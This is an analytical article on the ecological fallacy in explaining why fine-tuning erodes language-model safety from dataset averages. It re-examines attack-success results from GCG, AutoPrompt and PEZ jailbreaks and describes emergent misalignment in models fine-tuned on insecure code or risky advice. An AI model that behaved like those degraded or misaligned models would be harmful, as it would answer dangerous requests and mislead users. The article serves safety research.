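# The ecological fallacy in explaining model safety changes by dataset averages

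## What a training example's effect on safety means

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages. It can occur in research on language models, where people often explain a loss of safety by an average over the training data. In a typical case, a company takes a chat model that refuses dangerous requests and trains it further on its customer-service records. The new model answers many of the requests that the old one refused. Someone compares the records with another training set that did less damage, finds that the records have longer responses or more toxic language on average, and concludes that the long or toxic examples caused the loss of safety.

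Mean response length and mean toxicity are aggregate properties of a whole training set, but the conclusion is about particular examples in it. That conclusion may be right. It is also possible that the long examples were harmless and a few short ones did the damage, and comparing two averages cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters because people use such findings to filter data. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), for instance, links prompt length, sentiment and lexical diversity to changes in model safeguards across several datasets, and recommends using the findings to guide filtering.

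### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually pairs of a request and a desired response. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the desired responses more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (Hu et al., 2021) takes less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For the largest GPT-3 model, this cuts the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000.

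Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers usually measure how well this training holds by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, measuring ASR doesn't require an attack. Researchers often send the requests in plain form and have a second language model judge the replies.

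Ordinary data can raise this rate. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and responses. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of replies that received the worst possible score from a GPT-4 judge. After one pass through the data, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, also made both models less safe. Such datasets are called benign data because their examples have no openly harmful content, so toxic examples are unlikely to explain these results.

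Later work found the same weakness in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%.

A safety measurement from a single training run depends partly on chance. Each run starts from a random seed, which affects, among other things, the order in which the model sees the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times with identical settings and different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, though random sampling of the replies probably added to the spread. Someone comparing two datasets with one run each could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the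 data.

ASR also does not detect emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, summarises the original finding that models Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code began to behave badly on general prompts, while models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing, did not. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, distinguish this from an ordinary loss of refusals, because an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions while its treatment of harmful questions stays largely the same.

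### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration of the ecological fallacy is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to measure the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Of the foreign-born, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation across individuals was positive but small (+0.118). Robinson then treated each of the 48 states as one data point and correlated the percentage of foreign-born residents with the percentage of illiterate residents. This correlation was −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions it was −0.619.

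States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more likely than natives to be illiterate. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where native literacy was high. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that the state correlation should be −0.46, which still has the opposite sign to the individual correlation.

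A group correlation can also have the right sign but greatly overstate the relationship among individuals. Robinson found that the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across census divisions. A reader who saw only the last figure would have thought that race almost perfectly predicted whether a person could read.

Robinson never used the word "fallacy". Hubert and Wainer, whom Andrew Gelman quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), credit the name to Selvin in 1958 and trace the idea back at least to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Robinson did explain why researchers kept making the mistake. They wanted to know about individuals but had data only for areas, so they used the area figures without acknowledging the substitution. Much the same happens with training data, where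 computing a dataset's mean length takes seconds but measuring the effect of one example may take many training runs.

### An example has no outcome of its own

The analogy between datasets and states, with training examples as residents, holds only in part. Mean response length corresponds to the percentage of foreign-born residents, but attack success rate (ASR) does not correspond to the percentage who cannot read. A state's illiteracy rate is an average over its residents, each of whom either can or cannot read, whereas ASR is an average over test requests. A single training example has no ASR, because it is the trained model that refuses or complies, after all the examples together have shaped its weights.

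Robinson could check his state-level figure against data on individuals. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* describes such data, which link each person's explanatory variables to that person's outcome, as the ideal basis for causal claims about individuals. With training data, a researcher can record each example's explanatory variables (length, topic, toxicity) immediately, but must decide what an example's outcome is before recording it.

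The usual answer is a counterfactual: the effect of an example is the difference that its absence would make. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z))$$

Here *D* is the dataset, *z* is the example, *D* \ *z* is the dataset without it, θ\* is the trained model, and *m* is the metric measured on that model. If *m* is ASR, a positive value means the example made the model less safe.

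Training twice on the same *D* with different seeds gives two different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat the outcome of training as a distribution and define an example's effect as the change in that distribution. The simplest version compares the average over many seeds with and without the example, but this can miss a change in the spread. In one of their small regression tasks, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. If removing a training example had the same effect in a safety experiment, the average ASR would change little, but some runs would be much worse.

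Measuring effects this way takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT2-small, a tiny language model by present standards. With 50 seeds for each condition, the experiment took 2,550 training runs. ASR is also a coarse measure. On a test of 330 requests, one changed reply moves the rate by 0.3 percentage points, while changing the seed can move it by several, so the effect of one example among thousands will usually be too small to distinguish from random variation. In practice, researchers remove whole groups of examples and retrain, or they estimate the effect of single examples on a smoother measure than ASR, such as the probability the model assigns to a chosen harmful answer.

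### What the effect depends on

A training example's effect on safety can vary from one setting to another, partly because it depends on the other examples in the dataset. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 openly harmful examples, and the harmfulness rate rose 90 points, from 1.8% to 91.8%. When they mixed in 100 safe examples, in which the model refuses harmful instructions, the rate after fine-tuning was 23.0%. In this mixture, the same harmful examples can account for at most 23 points, because the rate without them could not have been below zero.

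Their figures also show a weakness in the definition. Ten harmful examples alone produced a rate of 88.8%, almost as high as a hundred did. Removing any one of the hundred would probably change the rate very little, so a calculation that removes one example at a time would assign each an effect near zero, although together they account for 90 points. When a dataset holds many examples of the same kind, a small individual effect is therefore weak evidence that an example is harmless. It makes sense to measure the effect of the group as well, which need not equal the sum of its members' effects.

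The model and the training method matter as much. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples nearly eliminated Llama 3.1 8B's refusals. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before any fine-tuning, and 44.8% after 5,000. The LoRA runs also used a higher learning rate and larger batches, so LoRA was not the only difference. It would be odd to call those 100 examples dangerous or safe without saying how the model is trained on them.

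Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, and then fine-tuned the model on those answers. The resulting models fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than models trained on the original answers, which suggested to them that the damage comes from content that is new to the model. If they are right, an example's effect on safety depends on the model as well as the text, because an answer that is new to one model may be what another would have written.

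Finally, a training example's effect on safety depends on which behaviour is measured. In Rao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to harmless questions after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, but the fine-tuning had no strong effect on its StrongREJECT results. StrongREJECT tests how models respond to harmful requests.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a training example's influence only once the behaviour, the intervention (such as removing the example or giving it extra weight) and the training process that follows are specified. They tested how much these choices matter on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough that they could calculate influence exactly. Ranking the training images by their effect on the loss for a test image gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw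 score for it. Removing an image and giving it extra weight also produced different orders. The ranking for a single training step had almost no correlation with the ranking for a model that settles into a new optimum. Because the calculations were exact, none of these differences came from approximation error. Their size may well differ in a chat model, but there too, two methods that identify different examples as responsible may both be correct, because they measure different kinds of influence.

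### Three questions in one remark

"The new data were longer" can be given as an answer to three questions that each need different evidence: which dataset is riskier, which examples are responsible, and which property of those examples makes them responsible.

Finding out which dataset is riskier requires fine-tuning the same model on each, with several seeds, and comparing the results. But if datasets with long responses reliably produce less safe models, a developer can use mean length as a warning sign without assuming anything about individual examples, though it will miss some cases. A state's share of immigrants predicted its literacy in 1930 in the same way. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour outside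 their subject. An earlier, hand-made dataset of this kind consists of outdated bird names and makes a model act like someone from the 19th century. The search favoured datasets whose effects surprise human readers, so the collection shows that such data exist but not how common they are in practice.

Whether a training example is responsible for a change in safety depends on how the model would have behaved without it, given a particular dataset, model and training method. The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour again. A successful test shows that the examples mattered as a group, but it can't establish why. If the responsible examples are long, for instance, they may also contain more numbered steps or come from a different source, and any of these properties could explain the effect.

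To learn which property of a training example causes an effect, researchers have to change that property and hold the rest as steady as possible. The insecure-code experiments include such a comparison. Insecure code with an educational framing did not produce misalignment, so the security holes alone were evidently not enough to cause it.

Length, the possible explanation in the opening example, mattered in at least one such test. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they reintroduced the risky data. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the risky data could misalign the model again. This is better evidence about length than any comparison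 of averages, although shorter answers also contain less advice, which may have contributed to the result.

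## Why dataset averages can mislead about single examples

A dataset average leaves out which examples have which properties. Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, describes the same gap in medical research that compares regions instead of people. For each region, the researcher knows the marginal distribution of every variable, such as the share of residents who smoke and the share who have a disease, but not the joint distribution, so the researcher can't tell how many of the sick residents smoke. A training dataset's mean example length and its total damage to model safety are also marginal figures. They don't show whether the long examples did the damage, because many joint distributions fit the same figures.

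### Splitting a correlation in two

Suppose that someone knew how much harm each training example did. Write *x* for an example's length and *y* for its harm. The distance from an example's length to the overall mean has two parts: the distance from the example to the mean of its own dataset, and the distance from that mean to the overall mean. Harm splits in the same way. The covariance of length and harm is the average, over all examples, of the product of the two distances. Distances from a dataset's own mean sum to zero within the dataset, so the mixed products disappear and two terms remain:

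$$\mathrm{cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{cov}_B + \mathrm{cov}_W$$

The first term is the covariance of the dataset means, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. The second is the average covariance inside the datasets. Dividing by the standard deviations of *x* and *y* gives the correlation:

$$r = \eta_x \eta_y\, r_B + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\; r_W$$

Here *r*<sub>B</sub> is the correlation between dataset averages, and *r*<sub>W</sub> is the correlation between the examples' differences from their own dataset's averages. The quantity η<sub>x</sub>² is the share of the variance in length that lies between datasets, and η<sub>y</sub>² is the same share for harm. The more variance lies between datasets, the more the overall correlation depends on the averages. Robinson gave the same equation, solved for *r*<sub>B</sub>.

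An invented example shows how far the two parts can diverge:

| Dataset | Lengths | Harm | Mean length | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60 | 3, 1 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 90, 110 | 5, 3 | 100 | 4 |
| C | 140, 160 | 7, 5 | 150 | 6 |

The dataset averages for length and harm rise together in a straight line, so *r*<sub>B</sub> is +1. Within each dataset, the longer example does less harm, so *r*<sub>W</sub> is −1. About 94% of the variance in length and 73% of the variance in harm lies between the datasets, which gives *r*<sub>B</sub> a weight of 0.828 and *r*<sub>W</sub> a weight of 0.124. The correlation across all six examples is therefore 0.828 − 0.124, or about +0.70.

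Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that long examples are harmful and drop the longer example from each dataset. That would raise mean harm from 4 to 5, while dropping the shorter example would lower it to 3. If the harms of separate examples add up, dropping the longer examples would cut total harm from 24 to 15, and dropping the shorter ones would cut it to 9.

The pooled correlation of +0.70 also describes individual examples, and it supports a different filter. Dropping the three longest of the six examples removes all of dataset C and the longer example in B, which lowers mean harm to 3. This helps a developer who is choosing among all six. A developer who has only dataset C and wants to know which half to delete needs the within-dataset correlation, which is negative.

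A pooled correlation near zero can also come from two strong relations that cancel. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a commentary on a county-level study of infant mortality, includes a table of sixteen hypothetical individuals in four groups. The group means correlate at 0.998, but the correlation across individuals is −0.072. The formula above gives a within-group correlation of about −0.94, so the strong negative relation within groups is almost exactly offset by the positive relation between them.

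Robinson's equation implies that a correlation between group averages can equal the overall individual correlation only if the correlation within the groups is at least as strong as the overall one. He thought this was rare, because people in the same area tend to resemble each other, and a correlation is usually no stronger in a homogeneous group than in the whole population.

### When the datasets differ in something else

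In the invented example, each extra unit of length goes with 0.1 less harm inside every dataset but 0.04 more harm across the dataset averages. The difference comes from the datasets' baselines, which are the harm values found by extending the line inside each dataset back to a length of zero. They are 7 for A, 14 for B and 21 for C. The baseline rises by 0.14 for each unit of mean length, so the slope across the averages is −0.1 + 0.14 = 0.04.

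Any confounder that differs between the datasets could produce such baselines. For example, A might come from a technical manual and C from a forum whose answers are longer and more reckless. The forum's short answers might be at least as dangerous as its long ones, in which case length would only indicate where the text came from.

In the 1968 US presidential election, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, as one would expect, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) cites a survey in which only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The North Carolina pattern came from white voters, who supported Wallace more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black. An analyst could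 not tell from the county averages alone which state's slope was misleading.

Data on individuals do not remove confounding by themselves. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* considers an outcome that depends on an exposure *x* and on a second variable *z*, through some function *h*. If the researcher leaves *z* out, the slope across individuals is wrong by

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, h(z)]}{\mathrm{var}[x]}$$

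The same can happen within a single training set if the long answers are mostly about one topic. Comparing examples from the same dataset controls for what they all share, such as a common source, but not for differences between them, such as topic.

### Thresholds

An average can mislead even when no second variable is involved. Suppose a training example does harm if and only if its toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. One dataset has 1,000 examples, all with a toxicity of 0.02. Another has 20 examples at 1.0 and 980 at 0. Both have a mean of 0.02, but only the second contains harmful examples. A third dataset, with every example at 0.4, has a mean twenty times as high and no harmful examples.

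This happens because a dataset's average harm is the average of *h*(*z*), which the mean of *z* determines only when *h* is a straight line. It can happen without a sharp threshold. If harm grew with the square of toxicity, the first dataset would have an average harm of 0.0004 and the second 0.02, fifty times as much.

A researcher who knew the threshold could report the share of examples above it, which would distinguish these datasets correctly. When the threshold is unknown, as it usually is, a histogram of toxicity is more useful than the mean because it at least shows whether a few extreme examples account for most of the total.

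A second kind of threshold applies to the whole training set. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ten harmful examples did almost as much damage as a hundred. A straight line fitted to dataset averages would misrepresent such a relation even if every harmful example were identical.

### The choice of groups

The correlation between averages also depends on which examples each dataset contains. Pairing the same six examples differently, with lengths 40 and 140, 90 and 110, and 60 and 160, gives three datasets with mean lengths of 90, 100 and 110 and mean harms of 5, 4 and 3. Their averages correlate at −1 instead of the earlier +1. Pairing 40 with 160, 60 with 140, and 90 with 110 gives every dataset a mean length of 100 and a mean harm of 4, so the correlation between averages is undefined. The correlation across the six individual examples is +0.70 for all of these pairings.

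The size of the groups also matters. Robinson's correlations between averages became stronger when he replaced states with larger census divisions, and his equation explains why. When small areas merge, each new area is more mixed, so less of the variance lies between areas, which raises the correlation between averages. The correlation within areas also tends to grow, which lowers the correlation between averages, but Robinson found this effect much weaker. Merging twenty fine-tuning datasets into five broad categories could likewise make a property look more predictive, even if the examples stayed the same.

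King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, shows that the way people are grouped affects the estimates. Grouping them by the explanatory variable introduces no bias on average. Random grouping doesn't either, but it makes the estimates very noisy, and more so as the groups get larger. Grouping by the outcome introduces bias. King therefore advises special caution with electoral districts that politicians drew for partisan advantage, because past votes helped determine the boundaries.

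In the original arrangement, datasets A, B and C group the examples by length, the explanatory variable. The dataset averages give a slope of 0.04, reasonably close to the slope of 0.032 across all six examples. However, the slope within each dataset is still negative, so the averages reflect only the pooled relation.

People usually assemble fine-tuning datasets from one source, on one topic or for one purpose, rather than by length or at random. The source, topic or purpose may be related to both length and harm. Collecting examples because they look dangerous comes close to grouping them by the outcome. If a comparison includes both such collections and ordinary instruction data, it may show a strong correlation between toxicity and harm because the compilers had already separated the examples by how harmful they seemed.

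### How little the averages fix

Before making any assumptions, one can ask which individual-level facts the averages rule out. Suppose that 20 of 100 training examples are lists and that 10 of the 100 are responsible for a loss of safety. If *L* is the number of lists, *R* the number of responsible examples and *n* the number that are both, then

$$\max(0,\, L + R - 100) \le n \le \min(L, R)$$

With these figures, *n* can be anything from 0 to 10, so lists may account for none, some or all of the responsible examples. If *n* is 10, half of the lists are responsible and no other examples are. If *n* is 0, no list is responsible, and one in eight of the other examples is. Kuriwaki and McCartan credit such bounds to Duncan and Davis (1953).

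The bounds are tighter when a dataset is nearly uniform. If all 100 examples were lists, all 10 responsible ones would have to be lists. With 95 lists, at least 5 of the 10 must be. This minimum mostly reflects how common lists are, so it is little evidence against them. Between 5% and 11% of the lists would be responsible, while the rate among the five other examples could be from 0 to 100%.

An average can still put an upper limit on the number of highly toxic examples. If 1,000 examples have a mean toxicity of 0.02, at most 40 of them can have a toxicity of 0.5 or more. But a developer can't tell from the mean alone whether any do.

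Researchers can narrow the bounds by making assumptions. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows each group's behaviour to vary linearly with the make-up of the area, and derives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. The study tests this method on 8,430 datasets with known individual-level answers, whereas earlier work used about a dozen. Safety researchers would find even the basic bounds hard to apply, because the calculation requires knowing how many examples were responsible, which averages alone do not show.

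### Firebaugh's rule

In some cases the step from averages to individuals is valid. Firebaugh stated the condition in 1978: the group mean must have no effect once the individual value is held fixed. For training data, write the harm of example *i* in dataset *g* as

$$y_{ig} = a + b\,x_{ig} + c\,\bar{x}_g + e_{ig}$$

where *x*<sub>ig</sub> is the example's own length, x̄<sub>g</sub> is the mean length in its dataset, and *e*<sub>ig</sub> is an error unrelated to either. Averaging over the dataset gives

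$$\bar{y}_g = a + (b + c)\,\bar{x}_g + \bar{e}_g$$

The slope across averages is *b* + *c*, while the slope inside a dataset is *b*. The two slopes are equal only if *c* is zero. In the invented example, *b* is −0.1 and *c* is 0.14, so the slope across averages is 0.04, which has the opposite sign to the slope inside a dataset.

The rule concerns slopes, so it is less demanding than Robinson's condition for equal correlations. If *c* is zero, the averages give the right slope, but their correlation is usually still too high, because averaging smooths out differences in harm that are unrelated to length. Even when the rule holds, then, a correlation of 0.9 between averages doesn't mean that length explains most of the harm from individual examples.

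*Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* explains that *c* can differ from zero either because confounding differs between the individual and group levels or because context has a real effect. Morgenstern's examples of context include living in a poor area, which may affect health at any given level of personal poverty, and infectious disease, where a person's risk depends on how many others are infected. Context also matters in fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues showed by mixing harmful examples with refusals. If the long answers in a dataset change what the model learns from the short ones, mean length has an effect beyond each example's own length.

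When individual outcomes are available, a researcher can include both terms in one regression. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* describes this model, which goes back to the economist Mundlak and separates the within-group effect, *b*, from the contextual effect, *c*. Averages alone yield only the sum *b* + *c*. A researcher with only averages must therefore justify assuming *c* = 0 from other knowledge, for example by showing that all the datasets came from one source and that the compilers varied only the length.

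### What ecological regression must assume

Political scientists often need to know how different groups voted when they have only each precinct's vote totals and population. Their traditional method, ecological regression, dates from a 1953 paper by Leo Goodman. It fits a line to the precinct averages and extends it to a precinct made up entirely of one group.

For training data, Goodman's method would fit a line relating each dataset's share of responsible examples, *Y*, to its share of lists, *X*. Suppose the line is *Y* = 0.05 + 0.20*X*. A dataset without lists would then have 5% responsible examples, and a dataset of only lists would have 25%. The method applies these rates to the non-lists and lists in every dataset.

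King describes a rival model, by Freedman and colleagues, that produces the same line, so the fit cannot show which model is right. The rival model assumes that both groups in a precinct behave alike and that their behaviour changes with the precinct's make-up. Here, lists and non-lists in the same dataset would be equally likely to be responsible, but both would be more likely to be responsible in datasets with many lists. In a dataset with 20% lists, both models predict that 9% of examples are responsible. Under Goodman's model, 56% of those would be lists, compared with 20% under the rival model.

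King doubts that Freedman's model is realistic, partly because its assumption could not hold if the precinct boundaries were redrawn. He also argues that other features of the data, such as the bounds for each precinct, can help resolve the ambiguity. The choice between the models is crucial for a filter. If lists are common in datasets from a bad source but are no worse than the other examples there, removing lists does no better than removing examples at random.

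Goodman's method can work even if lists are more harmful in some datasets than in others. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it is enough for variation in the rate for each type of example to be unrelated to that type's share of the dataset and to the dataset's size. They compare this condition to random assignment in an experiment. When the condition is implausible, a weaker version may hold among datasets that are alike in other respects, such as source and topic. The researcher then lets the rate for each type of example vary with these characteristics, predicts the result for datasets made up entirely of lists, and averages the predictions, weighting each dataset by its number of lists.

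Adding such controls can make the estimates unstable. If every dataset with many lists comes from the same website, controlling for the website leaves almost no variation in the share of lists. Kuriwaki and McCartan give an example from the 1968 election. The proportion of a county's population enslaved in 1860 would be a sensible control, but it correlates so closely with the Black share of voters that the regression becomes unstable.

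The method is also sensitive to unusual cases. In a simulation with 20 precincts that met the assumption, Kuriwaki and McCartan obtained an estimate of 0.509 for a true rate of 0.5. Adding one precinct with a very different make-up and voting pattern moved the estimate by more than 40 percentage points, although the true rate rose only to 0.53. Adding a control variable that identified this precinct brought the estimate back to 0.51. Studies that compare fine-tuning datasets often include fewer than 20 of them, so a single collection of toxic text could determine the slope.

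The problem also occurs in real data. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on elections where they already knew how each racial group had voted. Controls sometimes helped, but all the methods tended to overestimate how differently the groups voted. A similar bias in safety research would exaggerate the difference between types of training example.

In the voting case, a straight line is justified because a precinct's turnout is, by definition, the average of its groups' turnouts, weighted by group size. A fine-tuned model's ASR is not a weighted average over its training examples, and it need not rise in proportion to the number of harmful ones. A researcher who regresses ASR on the share of lists must therefore assume that the relationship is linear and that there is no confounding.

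### From examples to datasets

Inferences from individuals to groups can also go wrong, which *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* calls the atomistic fallacy. In the invented example, shorter texts do more harm within every dataset. Someone who knew only this might predict that dataset A, which has the shortest texts, is the most dangerous, but it is the safest of the three.

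Researchers who have learned to distrust averages may be especially prone to trusting scores for single examples too much. According to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, warnings about the ecological fallacy have encouraged a belief that individual-level associations are inherently closer to the truth about causes. A score for each training example is more detailed than a dataset average, but confounding can distort it too.

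Some relevant properties belong only to the dataset as a whole. Morgenstern calls these global measures and gives population density as an example. Likewise, neither the number of training examples nor the variety of their topics has a value for a single example.

Morgenstern also distinguishes the effect of a motorcycle helmet on a rider from the effect of a helmet law on a state's death rate. The law's effect depends on how many riders obey it as well as on how well helmets work. Likewise, the effect of a data filter depends on how many harmful examples it catches and how much damage the remaining ones can do. If ten harmful examples do almost as much damage as a hundred, a filter that catches ninety of the hundred can leave the model almost as unsafe as before, even if every example it removes is harmful.

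## Checking a correlation between dataset averages and safety

*Accidental Misalignment* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Accidental Vulnerability*) looked for properties of a training dataset that make a model easier to attack after fine-tuning. It reports the average of every property for every dataset, so readers can recalculate the correlations and see where they come from.

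### Six datasets and three attacks

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets of prompts and responses. Alpaca was the benign baseline, and three smaller datasets covered law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering. The other two, LAT-Harmful and CB-Harmful, contained harmful requests with answers that comply. The datasets ranged from 476 examples (cybersecurity) to 52,002 (Alpaca). The researchers stopped each run when the loss reached 1.3 so that the models would fit their data about equally well.

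They then attacked each model with three automated methods, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, which use gradients to search for wording that gets a harmful request past the model's safeguards. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies.

| Fine-tuning data | Mean response length (tokens) | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
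| None (original model) | – | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 65.1 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 56.4 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Law | 45.5 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 105 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| LAT-Harmful | 123 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| CB-Harmful | 374 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

The harmful datasets more than doubled the average ASR, and CB-Harmful more than tripled it. The other four raised it by one to three points.

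Pandey and colleagues computed 13 properties of each dataset, including length, toxicity, sentiment and lexical diversity, and correlated the averages with ASR using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Six properties correlated significantly with ASR: mean response length (0.714, p = 0.0009), mean prompt toxicity (0.708, p = 0.001), response toxicity (0.701), prompt diversity (0.613), response diversity (−0.714) and prompt sentiment (−0.664). The researchers took the correlation with response length to suggest that training on longer responses makes a model more vulnerable.

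The researchers called their findings preliminary. They had tested other models with only one attack, and they warned that experiments on one property at a time may overlook confounding.

### How many observations there are

A p-value depends on the number of independent observations as well as on the size of the correlation. The usual calculation for a correlation *r* across *n* observations starts from

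$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of *r* = 0.714 has a p-value of 0.0009 if *n* = 18 (*t* = 4.08). But mean response length takes only six values, one per dataset. With *n* = 6, the same correlation gives *t* = 2.04 and a p-value of about 0.11.

The 18 observations appear to be the six datasets paired with the three attacks, so each dataset's mean length enters the calculation three times. Recalculating the correlation this way from the table gives 0.707. If the engineering model had answered one more request under PEZ, the same method would reproduce all six significant correlations to three decimal places, so the small discrepancy is probably a rounding or copying error in one cell.

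If the CB-Harmful model is weak for any reason, it will probably be weak against all three attacks, so the three results are not independent tests of its training data. Treating them as independent is like measuring the blood pressure of six people three times each and reporting a study of 18 people. Averaging each model's results across the attacks leaves six pairs of values, with a correlation of 0.696 and a p-value of about 0.13.

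With only six datasets, an exact test requires a Spearman correlation of at least 0.886 for a p-value below 0.05, so only a nearly perfect ordering can reach significance. None of the 13 properties comes close. Testing this many properties also raises the risk of a false positive. If 13 independent properties had no relation to ASR, at least one would still pass the 5% threshold about half the time.

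### Without the two harmful datasets

A correlation that misses significance can still be real, so it helps to check which datasets produce it. Both harmful datasets are at the same end of the ranking for exactly six of the 13 properties, and these are the six with significant correlations.

A property that ranked the two harmful datasets above the other four, but ordered the datasets within each group at random, would have a correlation with ASR of 0.68 on average across the 18 pairs. The reported correlations for length and toxicity are only slightly higher, between 0.70 and 0.71. Nearly all of the relation therefore comes from the difference between harmful and harmless data, and any property that distinguished the two groups would have correlated with ASR about as strongly as length did.

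The pattern disappears among the four harmless datasets. From law to Alpaca to engineering, the average response length rises from 45.5 to 56.4 to 65.1 tokens, while the ASR falls from 21.7% to 20.4% to 20.0%. The cybersecurity responses are the longest, but they tie with the law responses, the shortest, for the highest ASR. The correlation across all four datasets is −0.11.

The two harmful datasets do fit the length explanation, since CB-Harmful has responses three times as long as LAT-Harmful's and a much higher ASR. But they also differ in their requests and in how fully the responses answer them, and comparing two datasets cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of length. Length may still matter within a dataset. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that the Alpaca examples it ranks as most damaging to Llama 3's safety average 354 tokens, compared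 with 138 for the whole dataset.

Toxicity has another weakness as an explanation, because harmful requests can be polite. The classifier that Pandey and colleagues used looks for offensive language, which a request for help with hacking need not contain. CB-Harmful consists of harmful requests, but its prompts have a mean toxicity of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 6.6% of them can score 0.5 or higher, so a developer who filtered out prompts at that threshold would keep most of the dataset.

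Even the sign of a correlation is easy to misread. The two harmful datasets have the most repetitive responses and the most emotionally negative prompts, but the paper's first version suggests that both traits may preserve safety. It bases the claim about repetitive responses on the negative correlation for response diversity, which means the opposite. A developer who followed these interpretations would filter data in the wrong direction.

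### Gaps of a few requests

Each attack used 80 requests, so one answer changes an ASR in the table by 1.25 points. Across the three attacks, the original model answered 45 of 240 attempts. The engineering model answered 48, the Alpaca model 49, and the law and cybersecurity models 52 each. The models trained on harmless datasets therefore differ by at most four answers, while the LAT-Harmful model answered 102 attempts and the CB-Harmful model 148.

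In any single attack, the largest gap between a harmless dataset and the original model is also four requests. Suppose that fine-tuning on law texts made four previously failed requests succeed and changed nothing else. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The actual evidence is weaker because some requests changed in the other direction. Under GCG, the law model answered three more requests about copyrighted material and two more about manipulation than the original did, but one fewer about cybercrime. Copyright requests, many of them for song lyrics or passages from novels, make up 21 of the 80.

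Under AutoPrompt, the models trained on the four harmless datasets each answered exactly 19 requests, but not the same 19. The engineering model answered eight cybercrime requests and one copyright request, while the Alpaca model answered seven cybercrime requests and three copyright requests. Equal totals can hide many differences in which requests are answered, though some of these differences are probably random.

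Pandey and colleagues also tested the models on requests without any attack. Of 400 HarmBench requests, the original model complied with 68, and the models fine-tuned on harmless data complied with 68 to 71. Of 280 JailbreakV-28k requests, the original complied with 42 and the harmless fine-tunes with 41 to 43. Fine-tuning on the harmful datasets raised compliance to at least 57% on both benchmarks. These larger tests confirm that the harmful data is dangerous, but they don't reliably rank the other datasets.

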